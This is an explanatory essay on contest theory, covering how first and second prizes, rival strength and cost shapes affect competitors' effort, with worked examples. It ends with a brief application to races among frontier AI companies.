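# Second-place rewards in races: how prize sharing affects trailing competitors, and what it implies for frontier AI

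## How a second prize enters a contestant's decision

In economics, a contest is a competition in which people or organisations spend work, money or time trying to win a prize, and do not get back what they spent if they lose. Economists call this expenditure "effort", and use contests to study promotions, lawsuits, elections, patent races and wars. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* gives examples ranging from chefs who want a Michelin star to nations that want territory. Many contests are winner-take-all, so only the top-ranked contestant gets anything. Others also give a prize for second place. How a second prize affects effort depends on details that people tend not to distinguish when they talk of "rewarding the runner-up".

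Two salespeople in one office compete for a year-end bonus. Whoever has sold more by the end of December gets 100 (the first prize), and the other gets 40 (the second prize). Neither figure subtracts the effort or expense of the year's work. The difference, 60, is the reward gap. In *Prizes and incentives*, Nalebuff and Stiglitz list sales bonuses, school grades and promotions as everyday examples of rewards that depend on relative performance. By October one salesperson (the leader) will probably be ahead of the other (the laggard). If the laggard sees little chance of catching up, he may work less, which economists call the discouragement effect, or stop trying altogether, which is called dropout.

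A contest also needs a rule for how effort affects who wins. In a lottery contest, or Tullock contest (after the economist Gordon Tullock), a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, so supplying three quarters of the effort gives a 75% chance. In an all-pay auction, the contestant who exerts the most effort always wins, and no one recovers the effort they put in. *A generalized Tullock contest* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2010) treats the two as cases of a single formula. If two contestants exert efforts x and y, the first wins with probability xʳ/(xʳ + yʳ), where r = 1 gives the lottery and an infinite r gives the all-pay auction. Exerting slightly more effort than a rival therefore gives a contestant a slightly better chance of winning in the lottery but guarantees a win in the auction.

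### Effort follows the reward gap

Call the first prize W1, the second prize W2, and the chance of winning p. A contestant gets W1 with probability p and W2 with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

p·W1 + (1 − p)·W2 − cost = W2 + p·(W1 − W2) − cost.

The right-hand side is the useful form because W2 stands alone there. The contestant receives at least that much whether it wins or loses. Effort can only change p, which multiplies only the gap between the prizes. Suppose another week of phone calls would raise a salesperson's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, and she would want at least 4 in return for the effort. If the prizes are 100 and nothing, the week is worth 5 to her, so she makes the calls. If they are 100 and 40, it is worth 3, so she doesn't make them.

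Nalebuff and Stiglitz describe the same incentive as a bet, in which any two prizes equal a safe income plus or minus a stake. The bonuses of 100 and 40 equal a safe 70 with a stake of 30, and contestants work harder when the stake is larger.

The result that effort depends on the gap between prizes, while their levels affect only the decision to enter, goes back to *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981). The paper sought to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president. In its model, a worker's output is skill plus luck, and each worker invests in skill until the cost of a little more equals the prize gap multiplied by the resulting increase in the chance of winning. Where luck dominates, extra skill changes the winner less often, so workers invest less at any given gap.

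The lottery contest gives definite amounts. Let one contestant spend x and its rival y, in the same money as the prizes. The first contestant's payoff is

W2 + (W1 − W2)·x/(x + y) − x.

If a contestant spends x and its rival spends y, one more unit of x raises the contestant's chance of winning by y/(x + y)². With a first prize of W1 and a second prize of W2, it keeps spending until (W1 − W2)·y/(x + y)² = 1. Two equal rivals settle at x = y, which reduces the condition to (W1 − W2)/(4x) = 1. Each therefore spends (W1 − W2)/4, wins half the time, and expects to end up with W2 + (W1 − W2)/4 after subtracting its spending.

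With a first prize of 100 and no second prize, each rival spends 25 on effort and expects a net payoff of 25. If the second prize rises to 40 and the first stays at 100, each spends 15 and expects a net payoff of 55.

The same calculation shows how a rival's commitment can discourage a contestant. If the rival in the winner-take-all version has already committed 64, the best reply is to spend 16 and accept a one-in-five chance of winning. If the rival has committed 100, the best reply is to spend nothing. When the loser receives 40, a commitment of 60 is enough to make spending nothing the best reply. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014) note a similar effect in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*. In some well-known models of longer races, a contestant with a sufficient lead makes all the investment and the laggard gives up.

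The fraction of the reward gap that contestants spend depends on the contest's rules. Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, study contestants who can pay for any number of attempts, one after another, and submit the first result they find good enough. Two such contestants each expect to spend half the gap, twice as much as in the lottery contest, so each has an expected payoff of only W2 after costs. If each attempt costs 3 and the prizes are 100 and 0, both keep trying until they get a result in the best 6 percent of what an attempt can yield, which takes about 17 attempts on average. If the second prize is 40 instead, they accept a result in the best 10 percent, which takes 10 attempts on average.

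All of this assumes that contestants care only about the average amount of money they will end up with. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically equivalent contests*, call that assumption crucial to their results. To a contestant who values an extra pound less the richer they are, a gap of 60 between the prizes matters less when the loser gets 1,000 than when the loser gets 40. Raising the second prize while keeping the gap fixed therefore reduces that contestant's effort, as narrowing the gap would.

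### What a contestant must do to collect

Whether to take part is a separate decision that depends on the whole payoff, including W2. Lazear and Rosen's workers get nothing if they stay out, so they enter if they expect at least zero. In the lottery contest of Chowdhury and Sheremeta, players who do nothing still get the losing prize, so they exert effort only if they expect at least that much. The effect of a second prize on dropout therefore depends on what the money is for, and people use "second prize" for three quite different arrangements.

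The loser receives a consolation payment no matter what it does. A contestant receives an earned second prize only if it beats a third rival or completes the project after the winner has. A stage prize goes to the contestant that wins one step of a longer race, and that contestant keeps the money even if it loses the race.

A prize for winning one stage of a contest may not go to the runner-up. *Sequential contests with first and secondary prizes* (Iluz and Sela, 2018) analyzes a two-stage contest in which the higher effort in the first stage wins the smaller prize and the higher total effort wins the larger one, so one contestant can win both.

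In a two-person contest, second place is also last place, so a second prize is a consolation payment unless it comes with a condition. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that a designer who wants effort should not pay the bottom rank, because otherwise some contestants may do nothing and still receive money. With three or more contestants, a contestant must beat someone to finish second, and the results change.

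A numerical example shows the difference between a consolation payment and an earned second prize. Suppose the two rivals in the lottery contest are companies, and each must commit 30 at the start to complete the project at all, on top of whatever it spends trying to be first.

With prizes of 100 and 0, a company that enters against a rival expects 25 from the contest but must pay 30 to enter. It would lose 5 on average, so it stays out. The company already in the race then has no rival and almost no reason to spend on speed.

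If we add a second prize of 40 that a company gets only by completing the project, entering is worth 55 − 30 = 25 and staying out is worth nothing, so both companies enter. Each spends 15 on being first, which is less than the 25 each would have spent in a winner-take-all contest it could not leave, but much more than the near-zero effort of a company running alone.

Make the same 40 a consolation payment and the second company leaves again. Entering still brings 25, but staying out now brings 40.

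An earned second prize can therefore keep a contestant in the race but reduce its effort, so the two contestants' combined effort may rise or fall. In the literature survey *Multiple-Prize Contests*, Sisak (2009) concludes that a first prize always encourages effort, while second and later prizes have ambiguous effects. The example shows one reason for the ambiguity, which is that the same prize can reduce effort among contestants who would have competed anyway and bring in one who would not have.

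What the loser gets may also depend on how much the contestants spend. Chowdhury and Sheremeta analyze a contest in which one firm's research spills over to its rival, as it might where property rights in inventions are weak. If the loser of a winner-take-all contest for 100 gains one unit for every unit the winner spent, each rival's effort falls from 25 to 20, because copying gives the loser a consolation prize funded by the winner. They also describe a case due to Skaperdas and Gan in which the contestants borrow the money they spend and the loser goes bankrupt without repaying it. This also softens the loss, but effort rises to about 33, because the more a contestant spends, the more debt it escapes if it loses.

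### Dividing a prize and enlarging a market

Much of the theory, including *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests* (2001), assumes a fixed prize budget. Every unit added to the second prize then comes out of the first, so the gap between them shrinks by two units. For example, moving 30 from a winner's 100 to a loser who would otherwise get nothing reduces the gap from 100 to 40.

Markets have no such limit, because a product can attract more customers, and first and second place may then both pay more. The table applies the lottery formula to two equal rivals who are both in the race.

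| First and second prize | Reward gap | Each spends | Each expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 70 and 30 (the same 100, divided) | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 and 40 | 60 | 15 | 55 |
| 140 and 80 (both prizes up by 40) | 60 | 15 | 95 |
| 200 and 80 (both prizes doubled) | 120 | 30 | 110 |
| 200 and 100 | 100 | 25 | 125 |

Doubling both prizes in the contest for 100 and 40 raises the second prize from 40 to 80, but it also doubles the gap between the prizes, so each rival spends twice as much. In the last row of the table, the runner-up gets half of what the winner gets, compared with two fifths in the contest for 100 and 40. Second place has therefore improved both in money and relative to first place, yet effort is still higher, at 25 against 15. Effort falls only when the absolute gap narrows, and a growing market can easily widen that gap even as second place improves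 on both measures.

Effort here means money spent. If the prizes and the price of what the rivals buy both double, the rivals spend twice as much and buy the same quantity.

A company's revenue can be a misleading measure of its second prize. *The theory of contests* points out that p can stand for a share of the prize as well as for a chance of winning all of it. Suppose two companies divide a market worth 100 in proportion to what each spends. If one spends x and the other y, the first company's payoff is 100·x/(x + y) − x, exactly as in the winner-take-all lottery, so each again spends 25 and takes in 50. Both are competing as hard as they would for a single indivisible prize, though an observer who saw their equal and healthy revenue might conclude that the gap between first and second prize was zero and that neither had any reason to hurry. The revenue of the company in second place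 is therefore a poor guide to its incentives unless one also knows how that revenue would change if the company did a bit more or a bit less.

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose systems, are in a market of this open-ended kind. Ozdenoren and Erkurt assume a fixed prize in their model but say that AI laboratories differ, because a firm's earnings depend on the quality of what it finds and more than one firm can profit. Under the formula W2 + p(W1 − W2) − cost, whether a well-paid second place would let the leader slow down depends on how much the leader would lose by slipping to second, and on whether the laggard gets paid only if it keeps going. Some people also think the race risks a catastrophe that would destroy every competitor's payoff, whoever caused it. A leader that takes this risk seriously has a reason to slow down that the formula omits.

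## Dividing prizes among evenly matched rivals

When a race has a third contestant, finishing second requires beating someone. How much this matters depends on how the contest decides second place. *A multi-winner nested rent-seeking contest* (Clark and Riis, 1996) proposed a rule for lottery contests that many economists still use. Each contestant makes a single effort, which counts towards both prizes, like buying tickets in a raffle. The organiser draws a ticket for the first prize, removes the winner's other tickets, and draws again for the second.

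### A lottery with two draws

Suppose n equal contestants compete for a first prize W1 and a second prize W2. One of them spends x and each of the others spends y. Its chance in the first draw is

x/(x + (n − 1)y).

If a rival wins that draw, n − 2 rivals remain, and the contestant's chance in the second draw is

x/(x + (n − 2)y).

Now let everyone spend y, and consider what one more unit of spending would do for one contestant. Its chance of the first prize rises by (n − 1)/(n²y). Its chance of the second prize changes for two reasons. The contestant does better in the second draw if it gets that far, which adds (n − 2)/(n(n − 1)y). But it is also less likely to get that far, because it is more likely to have won the first prize already, and this subtracts 1/(n²y). Contestants stop adding effort when another unit would bring in exactly one unit of expected prize money, so each spends

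W1·(n − 1)/n² + W2·[(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)) − 1/n²].

For two contestants this is (W1 − W2)/4, the same as in the two-person lottery. For three it is 2W1/9 + W2/18, and for ten it is about 0.09W1 + 0.079W2.

The pattern follows from the two terms in the square bracket. The first is the reward for competing for second place, and the second is the comfort of having something to fall back on. With two contestants, the loser gets the second prize automatically, so the first term is zero and effort falls. With three, whoever loses the first draw must still beat someone to win the second prize, and this slightly outweighs the comfort. With ten, the comfort term has shrunk to 1/100, while nine contestants compete for second place almost as hard as ten compete for first. A unit added to the second prize then raises effort nearly 90 percent as much as a unit added to the first.

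For example, adding a second prize of 40 to a contest with a first prize of 100 reduces spending when there are two rivals, as before. With three rivals, it raises each one's spending from 22.2 to 24.4, and with ten, from 9 to 12.2.

Clark and Riis wrote their paper to correct an earlier formula by Berry. They rearranged the formula and found that effort affected only who won the first prize. The other prizes were consolation payments that went to losers at random, so a contestant who had spent nothing could still win one. In the three-person example, each contestant spends 22.2 when there is no second prize. Adding a second prize of 40 raises that spending if contestants compete for it, but lowers it to 17.8 if the prize goes to a random loser.

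Moving one unit from first prize to second lowers each contestant's effort by 1/(n(n − 1)), the difference between the two coefficients. If an organiser with a budget of 100 moves 30 of it to second place, total effort falls from 67 to 52 with three rivals, and from 90 to 87 with ten. The loss shrinks as the field grows but never reaches zero. In this lottery, an organiser who wants the most effort from a fixed prize budget should therefore pay only the winner. Adding extra money for second place still raises effort, provided at least three contestants are competing.

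### The ablest and the middling

In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how an organiser should divide £100 between a first and a second prize, and proposed a ratio of three to one. In *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests*, Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela point out that he never said what the organiser was trying to achieve. In their model, the organiser wants as much total effort as possible. Contestants differ in ability, meaning that the same effort is easier for some than for others, and each knows only their own ability. Whoever puts in the most effort wins for certain, as in an all-pay auction.

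In this model, more able contestants work harder, so the most able one is almost sure to come first. A larger first prize makes everyone work harder. A larger second prize tempts the most able contestants to ease off, since second place is no longer so bad, but it encourages those of middling or low ability to try harder, since they are more likely to come second than first.

Moldovanu and Sela consider three contestants whose cost per unit of effort is equally likely to be anywhere between ½ and 1. With a prize budget of 100, their formulas give the following efforts.

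| Cost per unit of effort | Effort when the winner gets 100 | Effort when first and second get 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the ablest) | 155 | 61 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 42 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 19 |
| Average over all abilities | 45 | 39 |

More than half of the possible contestants work harder when the prizes are equal, but average effort falls because the most able cut back so much. Moldovanu and Sela prove that a single first prize produces the highest average effort for any distribution of abilities, as long as effort costs are linear (every unit costs the same) or concave (each further unit costs less than the one before).

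The best way to divide prizes can change if costs are convex, meaning each further unit of effort costs more than the last. For example, the economist Avinash Dixit used to end his game theory course by offering $20 to the student who clapped the longest. Moldovanu and Sela report that when they tried this themselves, the pain rose steeply the longer they clapped, so they recommend several prizes.

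Convex costs favour sharing because the most able contestants already work so hard that extra effort is difficult for them, while middling contestants can still add effort easily. Weakening the incentive for the most able therefore loses relatively little effort. If cost rises with the square of effort in the three-person example, the best split is about 63 for first place and 37 for second. The most able contestant then exerts about a quarter less effort than under a single prize, and a contestant with a cost of 0.75 exerts about 14 percent more. Average effort rises by only about 4 percent, so an organiser would lose little by keeping a single prize even where sharing is better.

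In the same example, Moldovanu and Sela find that an organiser cannot match the effect of a second prize by charging an entry fee to keep weak contestants out. With a single prize, any entry fee reduces total effort, and without a fee, two prizes produce more total effort than one.

All these results concern a fixed budget. In *Optimal grading contests*, Goel (2022) also considers increasing a middle prize while keeping the others the same. In his model with linear costs, a larger second prize raises average effort if most contestants are unproductive and lowers it if most are highly productive. Field data show a similar division by ability when rivals, rather than prizes, are added. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* reports that in 755 software contests, most participants did worse when they faced more competitors, while the most skilled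 did better.

### When rivals know they are equal

*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) finds that making prizes more unequal always reduces effort when contestants are identical, know that they are identical, and have convex costs. This looks like the opposite of Moldovanu and Sela's main result.

Suppose three contestants compete for a prize budget of 100, whoever makes the most effort always wins, and the cost of effort is its square. If all three chose the same effort, any of them could win by doing slightly more. So no fixed level of effort is safe, and each contestant picks its effort at random from a range. They compete until each expects only to break even.

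Suppose the winner gets all 100. A contestant whose effort beats any one rival with probability t beats both with probability t², so its expected prize is 100t². To break even, its cost must also be 100t², and because cost is the square of effort, its effort is 10t. Efforts are then spread evenly between 0 and 10, averaging 5.

If first and second place get 50 each, the contestant wins 50 unless both rivals beat it, so its expected prize is 50·(1 − (1 − t)²). Its effort is the square root of that. Efforts now range only from 0 to about 7.1, but the average rises 11 percent, to 5.55.

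In both versions each contestant spends 33.3 on average, because that is its expected prize. A single large prize makes effort vary more, with some very high efforts and some very low ones. With convex costs, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so this variation reduces the total effort produced by the same spending. If costs were linear, both splits would produce the same average effort.

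Fang and colleagues find the same discouragement when more contestants join or when an organiser scales the whole contest up. They suggest that softer grading curves may get more work out of students, and that firms may do better to hold promotion contests within each division than across the whole company.

Fang and colleagues' theorem is about average effort, not the best effort. In the three-person example, sharing the prize between two contestants instead of giving it all to the winner raises average effort by 11 percent but lowers the expected highest effort by 11 percent, from 7.5 to about 6.7. An organiser who cares about the quality of the best entry should therefore prefer a single prize, even though the theorem still applies.

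*The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2024) connects the results for private and known abilities by letting ability take any finite number of values. When there is only one value, contestants know that they are identical, and with linear costs an organiser can divide the budget in many ways without changing expected effort. Sisak had guessed in her survey that several prizes might still be best when ability could take a few different values and contestants knew only their own. Baranski and Goel prove this wrong for contestants who all draw their abilities from the same distribution. With linear or concave costs, even a little uncertainty about ability makes a single prize strictly best.

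The break-even argument fails once abilities are private, because more able contestants keep some profit, and how much they keep depends on how the organiser divides the prizes. In Baranski and Goel's model with linear costs, moving money into first place still raises effort, but moving it between lower places can raise or lower effort. With two ability levels, making the prizes more unequal always raises effort if able contestants are common enough, but shifting money from third place to second reduces it if weak contestants are common enough.

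### How luck spaces out the field

In the models of private and known ability above, the highest effort always wins. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) instead uses the kind of contest Lazear and Rosen studied, where a contestant's result is its effort plus luck. All contestants are identical, so in equilibrium they all make the same effort, and luck alone decides the ranking. Extra effort then raises a contestant's prize only if it moves the contestant past whoever is just ahead. Prize money is therefore best placed where contestants tend to finish close together.

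How close evenly matched rivals finish depends on the failure rate of their luck. The term comes from the study of machines, where it means the chance that a machine that has lasted this long breaks down now. Here it is the chance that a contestant whose luck is at least some amount has only just that amount. If the failure rate rises as luck increases, a very lucky contestant is probably only slightly luckier than the next one, so the leaders finish close together. Drugov and Ryvkin prove that the whole budget should then go to the winner. If the failure rate falls, the leaders finish far apart and the stragglers close together. The organiser should then give everyone except the last contestant an equal prize.

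Drugov and Ryvkin's example of a falling failure rate is the Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are fairly common. If the luck of ten contestants follows this distribution, typical values might be 11, 5.5 and 3.7 for the top three and 1.2 and 1.1 for the bottom two. A little extra effort will hardly ever move the second contestant into first place, but it could easily lift the last contestant above the ninth. By their formula, the return on a little more effort is five times as high when nine contestants share the budget as when the winner takes it all.

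Between these extremes, the failure rate may rise and then fall. Drugov and Ryvkin give examples in which an organiser with ten contestants should pay the top three, or the top four or five. The best number of prizes grows with the number of contestants. If good luck and bad luck of the same size are equally likely, fewer than half the contestants should get a prize.

The lottery with two draws also fits this framework. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) notes that Fu and Lu showed how this lottery relates to contests in which luck is added to performance. The luck behind the lottery follows a distribution with a rising failure rate, which agrees with the earlier calculation that a fixed budget should go to the winner. The shape of the cost curve affects how much effort contestants make here, but not which split is best. In the contests of Fang and colleagues,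 by contrast, a convex cost is the only reason to share.

Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) study contests in which contestants must reach a minimum standard to get any prize. The winner should again take everything if the failure rate rises, but everyone who meets the standard should get the same prize if it falls. This equal prize resembles a second prize earned by completing a project, because even the slowest contestant receives it for finishing the work.

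The contestants in these models cannot choose how much risk to take. A later section covers laggards that can also choose to switch to a riskier plan.

### Thousands of contestants, or a chosen few

More than 30,000 people run in a large city marathon, and the US National Science Foundation receives over 40,000 grant applications a year. Olszewski and Siegel (2017), in *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, developed a method for contests this large that allows for differences in ability and for aversion to risk.

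In a large field, when one prize is raised, the contestants just below that rank compete harder for it, until their extra effort offsets the whole increase. Everyone ranked above it eases off a little, because settling for a lower prize has become more attractive. Nobody ranks above the top prize, so the first money should go there. But if contestants value each extra pound less than the one before, adding a pound to the first prize eventually does less than adding it to the second, then the third, and so on. The best schedule is then a long series of gradually smaller prizes. Prizes should also be spread out if each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. If, in addition, the very first unit is no burden, almost every contestant should get something. If the burden instead rises in proportion to effort and contestants don't dislike risk, a single grand prize is again best.

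Olszewski and Siegel say their method is not appropriate for designing a contest to find the single best product or innovation. In an earlier paper, *Effort-Maximizing Contests* (2016), they do consider an organiser who wants to maximise the highest efforts instead of total effort. Such an organiser should offer a small number of prizes, each as large as possible, whatever the contestants' costs, abilities or attitudes to risk. Olszewski and Siegel note that this matches crowdsourcing contests, which attract many people and usually reward only a few.

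In the model of Liu and colleagues, the organiser also decides who takes part, ranking applicants by ability and admitting only the best. To get the highest single effort, the organiser should admit two contestants and give the whole budget to the winner. Each extra rival reduces a contestant's expected prize, which lowers even the highest effort.

When effort costs are linear, the contest that maximizes total effort splits the budget equally among everyone on the shortlist except the last-place finisher. This differs from Moldovanu and Sela's finding that a single prize is best for linear costs, because the organizer here can exclude contestants. The last place must still go without a prize, but leaving a second place without one is wasteful, since excluding a contestant would make the others likelier to win a prize and therefore willing to work harder. The best shortlist is also quite short,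 with at most about 32 percent of the applicants in very large fields.

### Which assumptions fit costly research

The table gives the best way to divide a fixed prize budget under each set of assumptions. In every row except the last, the organiser wants to maximise total effort.

| Assumption | Best prize split | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal contestants in a lottery with repeated draws | Everything to the winner | A unit of first prize always adds more effort than a unit of second |
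| Private abilities, linear or concave costs | Everything to the winner | The ablest cut back by more than the others add |
| Private abilities, sufficiently convex costs | Two or more prizes, such as 63 and 37 | Middling contestants can add effort cheaply |
| Identical contestants who know it, convex costs, no luck | Equal prizes for all but the last | Effort varies less, so the same spending buys more of it |
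| Luck with a rising failure rate | Everything to the winner | The leaders finish close together |
| Luck with a falling failure rate | Equal prizes for all but the last | The stragglers finish close together |
| A very large field with convex costs or a dislike of risk | Many prizes that gradually get smaller | More money at the top does less and less |
| A shortlist chosen by ability, linear costs | Equal prizes for all but the last on the list | Excluding people works better than leaving them unpaid |
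| The organiser wants the highest single effort and can limit entry | Two contestants, everything to the winner | Extra rivals and extra prizes both weaken the best effort |

Research probably has convex costs. Doubling the pace of a project tends to cost more than twice as much, because the most suitable people are already working on it and parallel teams repeat some of each other's work. On its own, this favours sharing the prize. But the result from Fang and colleagues also requires that rivals know they are identical and that the biggest effort always wins. Neither condition describes research well, because laboratories only partly know each other's abilities and a well-funded project can fail.

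A model with luck therefore seems more suitable, but which kind of luck is unclear. Drugov and Ryvkin motivate heavy tails with data on book sales, film ratings, firm sizes and the like. Those data mix luck with ability and effort, so they don't show whether luck alone has a falling failure rate. If it does, the case for sharing a research prize widely is strong, but if luck behaves as it does in the lottery, the winner should get everything.

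The number of rivals may matter more than either question. With only two contestants, paying everyone except the last means paying only the winner, so the disagreement over how to split a fixed budget disappears. Results for large fields are of little use for a race among a handful of laboratories. The best split also depends on whether the goal is to maximise the highest effort or the total. How soon a discovery arrives depends heavily on the fastest team, and concentrated prizes do better much more consistently in models of the highest effort than in models of total effort.

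A market has no fixed prize budget, so the relevant effect is how effort changes when second place becomes more valuable and first place keeps its value. In the lottery, each unit added to the second prize lowers each contestant's effort by a quarter of a unit when there are two contestants, but raises it by about 0.06 with three and 0.08 with ten. Three evenly matched companies would therefore compete a little harder if second place were worth more, as long as they had to compete for it. If the third company were too weak to threaten second place, the other two would face nearly the same incentives as in the two-person contest, where a better second prize gives both a reason to ease off.

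## A second prize when one rival is far ahead

Contestants often know who is stronger before they spend anything, as when a small firm bids against a large one. In the last section's models, by contrast, contestants were either equal or unsure of one another's ability. When one side has a visible advantage, both sides usually spend less than equals would. A second prize can deepen this drop in spending or reverse much of it, depending on whether anyone has to compete for second place.

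### How a mismatch relaxes both sides

In a simple all-pay auction, two contestants compete for one prize, which is worth 100 to the stronger contestant and 40 to the weaker. The values may differ because the stronger contestant wants the prize more or because they find effort easier, since both affect behavior in the same way.

The weaker contestant will never spend more than 40, so the stronger one could spend slightly more than that, win for certain and keep almost 60. But if it always did so, the weaker contestant would give up, and the stronger one would be wasting most of the money it spent. If it then cut its spending to almost nothing, the weaker one would start competing again. Both therefore have to be unpredictable. The stronger contestant picks an amount between 0 and 40 at random, with every amount equally likely. The weaker one spends nothing 60 percent of the time and otherwise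 picks an amount in the same way.

Neither contestant can gain by spending differently. The stronger contestant wins with probability 0.6 + x/100 if it spends x, so its expected payoff is 100·(0.6 + x/100) − x = 60 whatever x is. The weaker contestant wins with probability x/40 if it spends x, and expects to break even.

On average, the stronger contestant exerts 20 units of effort and the weaker exerts 8, and the weaker wins one contest in five. In general, if winning is worth a to the stronger contestant and b to the weaker, their expected efforts are b/2 and b²/(2a), respectively, and the weaker wins with probability b/(2a).

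If winning had been worth 100 to both contestants, each would have put in an effort of 50. The weaker contestant's drop from 50 to 8 is the discouragement effect. The stronger contestant's effort also drops, from 50 to 20, even though its prize is still worth 100, because it only has to beat a rival who will never go above 40. Its effort is b/2, which doesn't depend on a, so raising a from 100 to 400 would leave its effort at 20 and reduce the weaker contestant's from 8 to 2.

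A consolation payment further reduces both sides' effort when one rival is far ahead. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the stronger contestant and 40 to the weaker. If the loser receives 20, the stronger competes for a difference of 80 and the weaker for a difference of 20. Efforts fall to 10 and 2.5, and the weaker side's chance of winning drops from 20 to 12.5 percent because the payment removes a larger share of its stake. If the two sides value the prize equally but differ in their costs, the payment shrinks both stakes in the same proportion, so both work less but the weaker side keeps its chance of winning.

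### Why favourites and underdogs react differently

In a lottery contest, the best reply to a rival who spends y is to spend √(a·y) − y, where a is the value of winning. This amount rises with y until y reaches a/4, then falls. If a weak rival spends a little more, it is worth spending more in response, but when a rival already spends a lot, each further unit of one's own spending is less useful.

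With values of 100 and 40, the two contestants end up spending about 20.4 and 8.2. The favourite (the contestant with the better than even chance of winning) would spend more if the underdog did, because the underdog is spending less than 25. The underdog would spend less if the favourite spent more, because the favourite is already spending more than 10.

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, analysed contests in which one side can commit its effort before the other moves. A favourite who moves first commits more than it would if both moved at once, and an underdog who moves first commits less. In the example, a favourite who moves first commits 40, the underdog gives up, and the favourite keeps 60 instead of the 51 it would expect if both moved at once. An underdog who moves first commits only 4, and both sides gain. The favourite cuts its effort to 16 and expects a profit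 of 64, while the underdog's expected profit rises from 3.3 to 4.

*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) tested the idea in the laboratory and found partial support. Favourites who moved first did overcommit, and underdogs often chose the best reply to the favourite's move. Total spending was significantly higher than when neither side could commit.

Dixit found that in a contest with many contestants, a contestant who can commit first will overcommit as long as none of its rivals is an odds-on favourite. In a contest between two unequal rivals, the stronger is always an odds-on favourite, so the weaker never meets this condition.

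### Two weak rivals and one strong one

The case for a second prize changes when the favourite faces two weak rivals instead of one. Szymanski and Valletti (2004), in *Incentive effects of second prizes*, studied a three-person contest in which more effort improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They showed that when one contestant is very strong, a second prize can be the best way to get the most effort from all three, including the favourite. They were partly motivated by sports leagues, which also care about competitive balance.

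In the extreme case, the favourite is sure of first place whatever the others do. Without a second prize, the two weak rivals have nothing to win and spend nothing. Adding a second prize S puts them in an ordinary two-person lottery for S, in which each spends S/4. If the second prize is 40, for example, each spends 10. The favourite has no reason to react because it is still certain to win.

In a real race the favourite can lose, and a second prize affects its effort in two opposite ways. The prize makes the weak rivals work harder, and by Dixit's logic the favourite responds by working harder too. But the prize also narrows the gap between the rewards for first and second place, so the favourite has less to lose by finishing second.

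Clark and Riis's two-draw lottery shows how the two effects balance. The figures that follow are calculated from that lottery and are not Szymanski and Valletti's. In this example, each unit of effort costs a weak rival 1 and the favourite 0.1, which makes the favourite ten times as productive.

| First and second prize | Favourite's effort | Each weak rival's effort | Favourite's chance of first place |
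|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 86 | 4.5 | 90% |
| 90 and 10 | 96 | 7.6 | 86% |
| 80 and 20 | 93 | 10.0 | 82% |
| 70 and 30 | 83 | 11.8 | 78% |
| 50 and 50 | 52 | 13.6 | 66% |
| 100 and 40 | 118 | 16.1 | 79% |

Moving 10 from first place to second makes all three contestants work harder, as one would expect from Szymanski and Valletti's result, and makes the contest less lopsided. But with prizes of 70 and 30, the favourite already works slightly less than under winner-take-all. With equal prizes it works far less, even though the weak rivals keep working harder as the second prize grows.

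The last row adds 40 for second place without reducing the first prize. The weak rivals raise their effort from 4.5 to 16.1, so the favourite raises its own from 86 to 118. If the rivals had stayed at 4.5, the favourite would have cut its effort to about 68, because the gap between the first and second prizes had narrowed. Among three equal contestants, the same extra 40 raised each one's effort by only a tenth.

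In this lottery, the effect of moving a small sum from the winner's prize to create a second prize depends on how strong the favourite is. The weak rivals put in more effort once the favourite is about 1.6 times as productive as they are. Total effort rises once the favourite is about 3.2 times as productive. The favourite's own effort rises only once it is about 4.5 times as productive, at which point it would win a winner-take-all contest 80 percent of the time.

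If the money for second place is added to the first prize rather than taken from it, as it can be in a growing market, the weak rivals always work harder. The favourite works less hard if it is between about 1.1 and 2.3 times as productive as the others, and harder if its lead is smaller. It also works harder if its lead is larger, because it has to do so to stay dominant. For example, when the favourite is twice as productive, adding a second prize of 40 to a first prize of 100 raises each weak rival's effort from 16 to about 23 and lowers the favourite's from 48 to about 45. The cut-offs would change under another rule for choosing winners, so I would put more weight on the pattern than on the exact numbers.

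### Mild differences and hidden ones

Most workplaces avoid mismatches this large, because people of very different ability rarely compete for the same job. In *The optimal allocation of prizes in tournaments of heterogeneous agents*, Balafoutas, Dutcher and colleagues (2012) therefore used Lazear and Rosen's model to find which prizes bring a firm the most profit when its workers differ only slightly. Many prize schedules are equally profitable when workers are identical, but with small differences in ability, the firm should pay only two amounts, a high one down to some rank and a low one to everybody below it. In a wide range of cases, relatively few people at the bottom should get the low amount.

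The reason is again discouragement. A weak worker has little chance of winning a prize reserved for the top few, but has a real chance of staying out of the bottom few, and so keeps trying. The firm can also pay such a worker less to take part. Balafoutas and colleagues let the firm choose how much to pay in total, so their result doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget, and their approximation holds only when the differences between workers are small.

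The strongest workers may respond in the other direction. *Player strength and effort in contests* finds that stronger players try harder than weaker ones when the winner takes all, but less hard when only the last-placed player gets nothing. A strong player is in little danger of finishing last. The paper argues that many models leave this out by assuming that stronger players find effort easier or value winning more, which always gives them more reason to work.

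It also matters whether contestants know who the favourite is. Minor (2010), in *Increasing Effort through Softening Incentives in Contests*, studied contestants who know only their own ability and found, as Moldovanu and Sela had, that sharing the prize makes the most able contestants try less hard and the rest try harder. When contestants face an upper limit on effort, Minor found that softer incentives matter most when abilities are similar, although one might expect them to help most when abilities are widely spread and the weak have most reason to give up.

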